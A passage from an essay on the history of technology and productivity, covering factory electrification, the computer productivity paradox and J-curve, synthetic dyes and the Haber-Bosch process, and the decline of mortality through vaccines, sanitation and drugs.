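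To explain why, David looked at how factories used power. A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were running, and by various estimates they used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

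At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. During the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could run while the others stood idle. The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

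Factories gained more from rearranging their machines than from cheaper power, since energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. With unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers could put machines in the order of the work and move materials straight from one to the next. They could also install cranes where the shafts had been. New factories could be light, single-storey buildings because the walls and roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Those reports came from firms pleased with their new equipment, so they may overstate the typical gain.

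Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose abruptly after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity had grown less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the same period, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in all 14 major industry groups except transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

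David and Wright give two main reasons why this did not happen sooner. Manufacturers already had serviceable plants built around shafts and belts, and scrapping them would have lost money. Electricity from the public supply was also expensive until large power stations and regional networks brought the price down. The real price of electric power fell only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but 10% a year from 1912 to 1920 (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms were building new factories anyway and could design them around electric motors.

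Higher wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended this mass immigration. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely. On that basis, Crafts attributes 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth in the 1920s to unit drive, about half of the acceleration.

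### Did factories need decades to adapt?

Economists now often cite electrification as a guide to AI, usually to argue that organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. More detailed data suggest that factories could adapt faster than the national figures imply.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied manufacturing in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. They expected electricity to help most where an industry used a lot of power and a hydroelectric plant could supply it cheaply. They therefore compared how the productivity gap between industries that used a lot of power and those that used little changed in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. This comparison removes the effects of national trends in each industry and of any general advantage of being near a river.

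Electricity raised productivity quickly in power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants. By 1900, output per worker in these industries was already growing faster within 70 kilometres of a plant than farther away. By 1920, proximity to hydropower had raised productivity 10% more in an industry with fairly high power use than in one with fairly low use. Within about ten years of electricity arriving, the power-intensive industries near the plants had also invested in more capital and employed people in a wider range of occupations, which suggests that they had reorganised their work. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, they found the familiar long delay. Electricity was slow to raise productivity nationally partly because few places had cheap power.

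Their data cover whole industries within counties, not individual factories. The figures are also mostly ten years apart, so they could miss a drop in productivity that lasted only two or three years while a factory changed over.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, uses records from individual factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. The share of textile producers using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. Damron followed the same mills over time to avoid crediting electricity with gains that came from good management, and found that electrification raised both output and productivity. But the mills did not run more night shifts or make better products after they electrified, which rules out two benefits historians had proposed.

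He also found that factories with water power were slower to electrify than those with steam, probably because they had already paid for their dams and wheels. Partnerships and individual owners were slower than corporations, which could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant sped up electrification, but only within about 30 kilometres. These results support David's point about old equipment that still worked. Together with the work of Fiszbein and colleagues, they suggest that the cost of switching and the lack of cheap power held factories back more than any difficulty in learning to use electricity.

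### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, but by David's figures it grew about 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988, while firms were filling their offices with computers. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox.

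David argued that it was too early to expect much from computers. They provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their machinery and equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. That put computers about as far along as electricity had been in factories in the early 1900s. Many firms were also fitting the new machines into old ways of working. They used personal computers as simple terminals for the large central computers they already owned, much as the Taftville mill had attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

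The productivity figures improved in the second half of the 1990s. The table shows estimates by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming. Crafts compared these estimates with his figures for steam. Computing here includes software and telecommunications equipment.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
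| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Contribution of computing | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Computing accounts for the whole acceleration, since the contribution of everything else hardly changed. Unlike the gains of the 1920s, these came from heavy investment in computing equipment and very fast productivity growth in the industries that made it. Crafts thought computers had probably not yet led firms to reorganise their work as productively as electricity had.

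Krugman describes the boom as a disappointment that petered out after about ten years. Syverson's slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), report that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, for example, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–21. American factories had been at the centre of the productivity surge from electricity, but ITIF's *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026) notes that their productivity growth has slowed sharply since 2005.

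### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure investment. A firm that buys computers usually also has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise its records. This work can be as valuable as the computers, but national accounts record most of it as a cost and do not count what it creates. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later.

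Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them work on a new system instead of making goods. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the new system lets the firm make 106 units.

| Year | Goods | Value of work on the new system | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with that work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
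| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Official figures would show productivity falling 10% in the first year and then jumping 18% in the fourth. The workers were just as productive in the first three years as before, but a tenth of their output was a system that the figures didn't count. The real gain in the fourth year was 6%. Some or all of that gain is a return on three years of investment, but growth accounting would credit it to total factor productivity. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, a little like the letter J. In a whole economy, where firms adopt the technology at different times, the dip would usually appear as slower growth rather than a fall.

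In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) tried to correct American productivity figures for investment of this kind, and found the largest effects for software. Corrected total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so it grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official measure between those dates. That matters when productivity is growing slowly, but most of the gap had built up by 2004. The correction raises growth before the slowdown as well as after it, so it does little to explain why the boom ended.

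The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening. Years of heavy spending with little gain in productivity can occur whether or not a technology will eventually raise it. Only the later rise distinguishes the two cases, and forecasters have to make their predictions before they can observe it.

### Was there a paradox at all?

Crafts thinks economists expected too much of computers too soon. Computing added almost 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to 1990, the period Solow complained about. This was nearly twice steam's contribution in its best two decades. Electricity, by the same method, added 0.56 points a year from 1899 to 1929 and 0.98 in the 1920s alone. Like cotton in the eighteenth century, computing was growing fast from a small base. Computing equipment accounted for only 3.3% of income in 1974–90.

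The comparison somewhat favours computers. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as more capital. Nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment for computers adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution before 1995 would be about the same as electricity's in 1899–1929, though still well above steam's.

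Crafts's argument explains why computers did not do more in the 1980s, but not why productivity growth as a whole was so poor. David had raised this objection to a similar argument by Sichel. By one estimate, American total factor productivity grew about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and then only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. The small size of the computer industry cannot account for that fall, so something that had driven growth when computers were rare must have weakened.

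During the post-war boom, output per hour grew about 3% a year, faster than in the computing boom of the late 1990s, but Krugman argues that radical new technologies did not drive that growth. If he is right, the usual sequence of invention, long delay and surge does not explain one of the most important periods of growth.

David and Wright argue that the electrified factories of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, as mass production spread through American industry and then to Europe and Japan. Damron notes that only 10% of American farms had electricity in 1930, so it still had far to spread. On this view, the post-war boom was a late result of technologies that were no longer new. This is compatible with Krugman's observation, but it makes the delay much harder to use for prediction. Electricity would have raised growth for about fifty years after 1919, whereas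 the computing boom lasted about ten, and an observer could not have told which to expect from the timing of their first effects.

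## Chemistry: from synthetic dyes to fertiliser and plastics

For thousands of years people dyed cloth, made soap and smelted metal without knowing what their materials were made of. A dyer knew that madder root gave a good red, but could not work out what might give a better one. By 1900, chemists at German companies were choosing a molecule on paper and then looking for a way to make it. The same companies later learned to make fertiliser using nitrogen from the air, and this fertiliser now helps to feed nearly half the world.

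The change began in the 1780s, when the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier carefully weighed everything that went into a reaction and everything that came out, including the gases. He concluded that burning things combine with oxygen, whereas most chemists at the time thought they gave off a substance called phlogiston. His 1789 textbook listed 33 substances that nobody had managed to break down further, and he and his colleagues renamed compounds after their ingredients. The old names were still in use in 1788, when William Austin reported making tiny amounts of ammonia from "phlogisticated air", which we call nitrogen. Within a few decades chemists could write formulas showing how many atoms of each element a compound contained.

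### Perkin's mauve and the structure of molecules

A formula does not show how the atoms are arranged. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student in London, tried to make the malaria drug quinine with little more than formulas to guide him. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Chemhistory* gives the equation he hoped for. Two molecules of a compound called allyltoluidine, plus three atoms of oxygen, contain exactly the right atoms for one molecule of quinine and one of water:

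2 C₁₀H₁₃N + 3 O → C₂₀H₂₄N₂O₂ + H₂O

The equation balances, but the reaction gave him a dirty reddish-brown sludge. He tried again with aniline, a simpler compound found in coal tar, and got a black sludge that contained a purple dye. He patented the dye, later known as mauve, the same year. It was the first coal-tar dye to go on sale, according to Johnson's *Making Ammonia* (2022).

Perkin could not have known why his plan failed. According to Imperial College London, chemists in 1856 knew the structures of very few compounds with certainty, and they did not establish the correct structure of mauve until 1994. The early dye makers therefore worked largely by trial and error. Competitors treated aniline with other chemicals, and one result, a red called fuchsine, soon helped drive mauve off the market.

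In the late 1850s chemists began to work out how atoms join together. Two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, for example, can form either ordinary alcohol or a gas called dimethyl ether, depending on whether the oxygen is near one end or between the carbons. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that benzene, a liquid found in coal tar, is a ring of six carbon atoms. Aniline and many of the dyes made from it contain the same ring.

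Chemists could find new dyes by trial and error, but they could not use it to make a particular dye. Once they knew a molecule's structure, they could look for a cheap substance with the same carbon skeleton and change only the atoms attached to it. Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann used this method in 1868 to make alizarin, the valuable red dye in madder root, only 12 years after Perkin found mauve by accident. They started from anthracene, which comes from coal tar and has three fused rings, as alizarin does.

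Indigo, a blue dye, took much longer. Adolf Baeyer could make it on a small scale by 1880, but the German company BASF did not start selling it until 1897. BASF needed a cheaper route than Baeyer's and large supplies of the ingredients, including sulphuric acid. One of its chemists, Rudolf Knietsch, developed a new process for making the acid, which worked so well that BASF went from buying it to selling it. Structural theory had shortened the search for the right molecule, but the cost of making the molecule still delayed its sale.

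### The industrial research laboratory

BASF, founded in 1865 to make coal-tar dyes, became one of the best examples of a new kind of company, one that employs scientists to make discoveries. In 1892 it had 78 chemists, 65 of them with doctorates. Chemists also held many of the industry's senior posts and made business decisions. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald attributed German industry's success to its systematic use of scientifically trained workers, and thought no other country could match the supply from German universities.

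The companies usually chose a product that people already bought, such as a natural dye, and had their staff look for a cheaper way to make it. They also bought patents and signed contracts with university chemists. BASF acquired the rights to alizarin soon after Graebe and Liebermann made it, and its chemists helped them turn the reaction into a factory process. Profits from successful dyes paid for longer searches, and several dye companies later went into drugs.

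A company laboratory could also check other people's claims. In 1900 Ostwald told BASF that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, using iron as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at BASF, repeated the experiment and found that the nitrogen in the ammonia had come from the iron.

It is hard to say how much more productive all this made chemists. Johnson estimates that the world had 1,000 professional scientists in 1800 and 100,000 in 1900, a doubling about every 15 years. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* reports that the number of new substances has doubled every 16 years since 1800. These rates are close enough that most of the growth in new substances could have come from having more people to look for them. But Johnson's estimates cover scientists of every kind, and a count of substances gives a useless one the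 same weight as a valuable one like indigo.

### Crookes's warning

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes, president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that the world was running out of wheat. His *Address of the President before the British Association* counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly in Europe and in countries settled by Europeans, up from 371 million in 1871. He reviewed each wheat-growing country and concluded that together they could add at most about 100 million acres to their existing 163 million. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the extra land would feed the growing population only until 1931.

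Farmers could get more from each acre with nitrogen fertiliser. Crookes took his figures from the experimental farm at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on the same field for many years. The field yielded 11.9 bushels an acre without manure, and 36.4 with about 250 kilograms of Chilean sodium nitrate an acre each year, along with other minerals. On these figures, raising the world average to 20 bushels would take an extra 12 million tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile exported. Crookes thought the Chilean deposits would last no more than four years at that rate.

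Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat cannot use nitrogen gas. It needs "fixed" nitrogen, which is nitrogen combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrate. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," Crookes said. He proposed burning nitrogen out of the air with an electric current. Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. a ton, and he estimated that his method would produce nitrate at £26 a ton with electricity from coal, or £5 with hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls.

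### Why ammonia was so hard to make

Ammonia has a simple recipe of one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃

Ammonia is hard to make because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are bound very tightly. Heat helps to break them apart, but it also breaks up the ammonia. The reaction runs in both directions until it reaches equilibrium, where ammonia forms and breaks up at the same rate. The hotter the gas, the less ammonia it contains at equilibrium. Most nineteenth-century chemists did not understand this. They worked at temperatures and pressures that were too low, and some, like Ostwald, were misled by nitrogen from impurities.

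Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe in Germany, measured the equilibrium and reported in 1905 that at 1,023°C and ordinary pressure only 0.012% of the gas was ammonia, too little for any factory to make money. At a meeting in 1907 the chemist Walther Nernst called Haber's numbers very inaccurate and urged him to repeat the work at higher pressure.

Pressure helps because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up less room. As long as the yield is small, it rises roughly in proportion to the pressure, so 200 atmospheres gives about 200 times as much ammonia as one. A good catalyst also helps, because it lets the reaction run fast enough at a lower temperature, where more of the ammonia survives, though it does not change the equilibrium itself. On 2 July 1909 Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed BASF a small apparatus that made ammonia continuously, using high pressure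 and a catalyst of osmium, a rare metal.

### From the bench to the factory

BASF put Bosch in charge of building a full-sized plant. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), he lists three problems that his teams worked on at the same time: obtaining cheap, pure gases, finding a better catalyst, and building equipment that could withstand the heat and pressure.

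Osmium worked well but was very scarce. Bosch put the world's supply at a few kilograms and Johnson at several dozen, and BASF had bought it up. Alwin Mittasch, who ran the search for a replacement, could test 50 to 100 materials a week. By Bosch's account, 24 small test reactors ran day and night for years, and the tests eventually numbered 20,000. Johnson writes of more than 20,000 different materials and mixtures, but Bosch's figure may include many repeat tests of the same one.

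The best catalyst was iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali. Haber wrote in 1910 that they had tried pure iron hundreds of times, and that it now worked when impure. BASF's first patent on mixed catalysts dates from January 1910, six months after Haber's demonstration. At 100 tests a week, Mittasch's team would have run fewer than 3,000 tests in that time, so most of the 20,000 tests were probably for improving the catalyst and checking for a better one.

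Haber could use theory to calculate how much ammonia to expect at a given temperature and pressure, but nobody could predict which solid would speed up the reaction. More than a century later, chemists still could not fully explain the catalyst that Mittasch's team found. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) presents new findings on how the additives in the industrial catalyst work.

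The equipment caused the worst surprises. The first two large steel reactor tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had started out as a metallurgist, found that hydrogen was getting into the steel and removing the carbon that made it strong. Since he could not keep the hydrogen out, he lined a strong steel tube with a thin layer of soft steel and drilled holes in the outer tube. Any hydrogen that seeped through the lining could then escape before it weakened the outer tube. The first reactor of this kind dates from March 1911. At first, no compressor ran for more than half a day without stopping, but BASF eventually built ones that ran for six months.

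The plant opened in 1913 at Oppau, near BASF's main works, four years after the demonstration and 15 years after Crookes's speech. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* puts its output in the first year at 40 tons of ammonia a day. If the 180 million tons in the title is today's yearly total, world output has doubled about every eight years since 1913.

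War drove much of the early growth. The Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914. The country needed fixed nitrogen for explosives as well as crops, so it built another huge plant at Leuna. After the war the industry spread to other countries, using British, Italian and French versions of the process, as Travis describes in *First Steps*.

Most of the world's farmers started using large amounts of synthetic fertiliser much later. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) reports that cereal crops recovered about 80% of the nitrogen applied to them in 1960 but only about 30% in 2000, which means farmers were using over two and a half times as much nitrogen for the same amount of grain. Harvests were growing too, so much of the increase in fertiliser use came half a century or more after Oppau. One reason for the delay was that traditional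 tall wheat tended to fall over when heavily fertilised, and short-stemmed varieties spread widely only from the 1960s.

### How many people it feeds

Erisman et al. estimate that nitrogen fertiliser fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. To get these figures, they estimated how many people farmers could have fed without the fertiliser, assuming that better seeds, machines and methods would still have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000.

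A simplified version of their calculation gives a similar answer. By their figures, a hectare of cropland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If improvements other than synthetic nitrogen had raised productivity by only 20%, a hectare would have supported about 2.3 people without the fertiliser. That is 53% of the actual number, so the other 47% depended on it. If those other improvements had raised productivity by 50%, the dependent share would drop to about a third.

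In *Detonator of the population explosion*, the energy and environmental scientist Vaclav Smil gives a slightly lower estimate, that almost two-fifths of the world's population would not be alive without the process. Two-fifths to a half is therefore a reasonable range, as long as people keep eating and farming as they do now. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, but only 17 million tonnes reached people in food. Much of the rest polluted air and water. With less waste and less meat, the world could feed the same number of people on less fertiliser.

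### What Crookes got right and wrong

Crookes was right that nitrogen would limit harvests, that natural deposits could not supply enough of it, and that chemists could get it from the air. He expected them to do so before the shortage arrived. But he was wrong about the method. He favoured making nitrate with electricity, which companies tried, but it took far more energy than the Haber-Bosch process.

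Crookes was also wrong about the date. In 1931 the world had so much wheat that its price had collapsed. Most farmers still used little or no synthetic fertiliser, so it was not the main reason for the surplus. Crookes had underestimated how much wheat they could grow without it. For example, he had stressed how slowly Canada's wheat area was growing, but by the 1920s Canada was one of the world's largest wheat exporters. Lawes and Gilbert, whose results he had used, did not share his alarm.

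He also greatly underestimated how much nitrogen the world would use. His figure of 12 million tons of nitrate contained about 2 million tons of nitrogen. Farmers now use about 50 times as much, though on all crops, not just wheat. He feared for the bread-eaters of Europe and its settlements, but Smil's examples of people who depend on the process are children in China, Egypt and Java.

The Spectator compared the speech at the time to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 warning that coal would run short. Crookes identified the nitrogen problem from field trials and simple arithmetic, and that part of his forecast has held up well. His date of 1931 depended on guesses about land, population and yields in a dozen countries, and an error in any one could move it by decades.

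### Plastics, fibres and the search for new materials

Other companies took up high-pressure chemistry. In 1933, chemists at the British company ICI were heating ethylene gas at very high pressure when they found a waxy white solid in the apparatus. It was polyethylene, now the most widely used plastic. The invention of nylon was more deliberate. In 1920, the German chemist Hermann Staudinger had argued that materials such as rubber consist of very long chains of atoms. Wallace Carothers, at the American company DuPont, set out to build such chains and made nylon in 1935. Nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in 1940.

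There is some evidence that major new materials have since become rarer. Today's most widely used plastics, such as polyethylene, PVC, polystyrene, polyester and polypropylene, were all in commercial production by the end of the 1950s. But a new material can take decades to spread, so a list of the most widely used ones would contain mostly old materials even if chemists were still inventing at the same pace. Such a list also leaves out materials that are important but used in small amounts, such as those in lithium-ion batteries.

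The number of new substances is a poor measure of progress in chemistry, although it shows no slowdown. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* explains that chemists often make a new compound by combining a less familiar substance with a well-known one, such as acetic anhydride. They can keep doing this for a long time without finding another material as important as nylon. The case for a slowdown is fairly good for bulk plastics but much weaker for materials in general.

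## Medicine: from germ theory to antibiotics and slower drug discovery

Doctors could prevent smallpox by 1800, but they could cure very few infections before the 1930s. In between, they learned to anesthetize patients for surgery, keep wounds clean and identify the microbes that caused the most feared diseases.

| Year | Advance |
|---|---|
| 1796 | Edward Jenner vaccinates a boy against smallpox |
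| 1846 | William Morton demonstrates ether as an anaesthetic in Boston |
| 1867 | Joseph Lister publishes his method of antisepsis, which uses carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds |
| 1882 | Robert Koch identifies the bacterium that causes tuberculosis |
| 1910 | The German company Hoechst starts selling Salvarsan, a synthetic drug for syphilis |
| 1922 | Doctors in Toronto treat a diabetic boy with insulin |
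| 1935 | Gerhard Domagk reports on Prontosil, the first sulfa drug |
| 1941 | Doctors in Oxford treat a patient with penicillin |
| 1944 | American doctors treat tuberculosis with streptomycin |

Death rates fell well before most of the drugs arrived. The table below gives rounded figures for England and Wales. Life expectancy for the first two periods comes from *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* (Hinde and Harris, 2019), and the rest comes from official statistics.

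| Period | Life expectancy at birth | Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 41 | 154 |
| 1901–10 | 50 | 128 |
| About 1931 | 61 | 66 |
| About 1951 | 69 | 30 |
| About 2001 | 78 | 5 |

Life expectancy rose 37 years over the whole period, and 20 of those years came before sulfa drugs or penicillin. Infant mortality was about as high in the 1890s as in the 1850s, so the gains of the later nineteenth century went mostly to older children and young adults. Infant mortality then more than halved by 1931.

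### A vaccine without a theory

People could make progress against smallpox without a theory of disease because its rash was easy to recognise and anyone could see that survivors did not catch it again. Long before Jenner, people in China, India and the Ottoman Empire deliberately infected healthy people with material from a mild case, a practice called inoculation. During an epidemic in Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people, and about 2% of them died. Among the nearly 6,000 who caught smallpox naturally, about 14% died. This was not a controlled trial, but the difference was large enough to persuade many people.

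Jenner, a country doctor, had heard that dairy workers who caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, never got smallpox. In May 1796 he scratched cowpox matter into the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. Some weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Vaccination was safer than inoculation, and a vaccinated person could not start a smallpox outbreak.

Jenner's method depended on luck, because smallpox happened to have a mild relative that protected against it. Doctors knew of no such relative for cholera or rabies, and the next vaccines for people did not come until 1885. By then Louis Pasteur had a more general method, which was to weaken the agent of a disease in the laboratory and then inject it. As with dyes, theory let researchers search deliberately for more successes after trial and error had produced the first.

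Anesthesia and antisepsis spread through surgery at very different speeds. Surgeons in London were using ether about two months after Morton's demonstration. Antisepsis took decades to become routine, even though deaths among Lister's amputation patients in Glasgow fell from 16 of 35 before he used carbolic acid to 6 of 40 afterwards. Those numbers are small, and other surgeons could attribute the improvement to chance or better nursing. They could also see at once that ether stopped a patient's pain, whereas carbolic acid stung their hands and prevented infections that might not have appeared for days.

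### Why most cures came decades later

By 1900 researchers had identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, cholera, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases. This knowledge helped prevent disease straight away, since cities could filter water and surgeons could boil their instruments. Curing patients was harder. Carbolic acid, for example, kills bacteria on a scalpel but also kills human cells, so doctors could not use it inside the body. Some treatments did work, including an antitoxin from the blood of immunised horses, which doctors used against diphtheria from the 1890s.

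The German scientist Paul Ehrlich noticed that some dyes coloured microbes but not the tissue around them. He reasoned that a poison might attach to microbes in the same selective way. His laboratory tested hundreds of arsenic compounds, and in 1909 his colleague Sahachiro Hata found that number 606 cured syphilis in rabbits. Hoechst sold it as Salvarsan. For more than twenty years after that, similar searches found nothing that worked well against common bacteria.

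Domagk, who worked for the dye and drug maker Bayer, tested compounds in infected mice. This mattered because Prontosil does nothing to bacteria in a test tube. It works only after the body splits the molecule, which releases a simpler substance called sulfanilamide. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris discovered this in 1935. Chemists had first made sulfanilamide in 1908, 27 years before anyone knew it could cure many deadly infections. Its patent had expired, so any company could now sell it cheaply.

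Insulin took about as long. In 1889, researchers showed that removing a dog's pancreas gave it diabetes, but for three decades nobody could extract the missing substance in a form patients could tolerate. Once Frederick Banting, Charles Best and their colleagues in Toronto managed it, supply grew quickly because slaughterhouses already had plenty of pancreases. The drug company Eli Lilly was selling insulin by 1923.

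### What lowered mortality before the drugs

The physician Thomas McKeown gave the most influential answer in the 1960s and 1970s. He used official records of causes of death in England and Wales to see which diseases had declined. By his count, airborne infections such as tuberculosis accounted for 44% of the fall in mortality between about 1850 and 1901, infections from water and food for 33%, other infections for 15%, and everything else for 8%.

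McKeown then reasoned by elimination. Doctors had no effective drug for tuberculosis until the 1940s, and clean water could not stop a disease that spread through the air. He concluded that better food had made people more resistant to infection. According to AcaWiki's summary of *An Interpretation of the Decline of Mortality in England and Wales*, he also considered nutrition the main influence on airborne infections in the twentieth century. This method works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and people were also moving into better housing and isolating the sick. McKeown had little direct evidence that diet was responsible.

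The historian Simon Szreter criticized the argument in 1988. He said McKeown had overestimated the decline in tuberculosis and other airborne infections, and had therefore given too little credit to sewers, clean water and the local officials who fought for them.

Hinde and Harris reanalysed the death records with a newer method. They calculated how much changes in mortality from each cause added to life expectancy, allowing for people who escape one disease and later die of another. Of the 9.05 years that England and Wales gained between the 1850s and 1901–10, tuberculosis of the lungs accounted for 2.25 years, or 25%. Waterborne diseases and typhus together accounted for 17%, scarlet fever for 13% and other lung diseases for 6%. A mixed group of other causes made up the remaining 39%, so the explanation for much of the gain is still open to debate.

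Until 1869, officials listed typhoid, which spreads through water, under the same heading as typhus, which spreads through lice. The combined death rate fell from 0.88 per thousand in the 1860s to 0.38 in the 1870s, one of the largest improvements of the century. Partly because of these records, nobody can say how much of the drop was due to cleaner water.

Comparing towns with rural districts gives a better test of Szreter's view. Towns borrowed far more per head for water and sewers, so if he is right, deaths should have fallen faster there. Deaths from diarrhoea did fall fastest in the most crowded places between the 1860s and the 1880s. But deaths from tuberculosis fell at almost the same rate everywhere, which is hard to explain if urban sanitation was the main cause. This doesn't show that McKeown was right either, because better food is only one of several things that could have reached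 both town and country.

The economist Jonathan Chapman estimates that infrastructure investment explains about 60% of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. He measured investment by each town's outstanding debt. Hinde and Harris object that a town with a large debt in 1871 might have built its waterworks twenty years earlier, or might not have started yet. They date spending by when towns asked permission to borrow. By that measure, spending rose around 1865, shortly before deaths from waterborne diseases began to fall, and was highest between 1890 and about 1905, when those deaths fell again. The timing fits Szreter's account for these diseases, but two waves of spending and two falls in mortality are limited evidence.

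Towns didn't always act on what they knew. In Sandwich, a small town in Kent, the medical officer began raising concerns about the water supply in 1879. The council took little notice until 1882, when the mayor died of typhoid. The town's new waterworks opened in 1894.

### Clean water in American cities

American cities offer more to compare because they started filtering and chlorinating their water in different years. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller used records from 13 cities between 1900 and 1936 to test whether a city's death rate fell after it cleaned its water, compared with its own earlier trend and with cities that had not yet cleaned theirs. They concluded that clean water explained 43% of the fall in total mortality and 74% of the fall in infant mortality.

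Both figures contained an arithmetical mistake, which Cutler and Miller corrected in an *Erratum*. They had estimated that clean water lowered the natural logarithm of total mortality by 0.13, which is a fall in mortality of 1 − e^(−0.13), or 12.2%. Mortality fell 30% over the whole period, so clean water accounted for 12.2 ÷ 30, or 41%, of the decline. The same correction lowered its share of the decline in infant mortality to 59%.

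A larger revision followed when Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees checked the data. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists reported errors in 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths. Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted in *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* that several of the mistakes were real. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality from −0.43 to −0.13. Filtration would then have reduced infant deaths by about 12%, which is about a fifth of the total fall of 62%.

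They did not give way on total mortality, where they still put the share at 38%. The disagreement there comes down to two choices that sound trivial:

- A death rate is deaths divided by population, but the census counts people only once a decade. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official rates that assumed cities were still growing as they had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues drew a line between the 1910 and 1920 counts instead. This changes the effect of filtration from −0.13 to −0.08, and by the same arithmetic as before its share drops to about a quarter.
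- Some cities installed their filters in stages. Philadelphia opened plants between 1902 and 1909. Anderson and colleagues date its filtration to 1906, whereas Cutler and Miller used 1908 and now prefer 1909. With the critics' dates the effect is −0.09, but if a year with partial filtration counts as a full one it becomes −0.15.

Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates, and none gave a result outside their original margin of error. But that margin was wide because they had only 13 cities, so the check offers limited reassurance.

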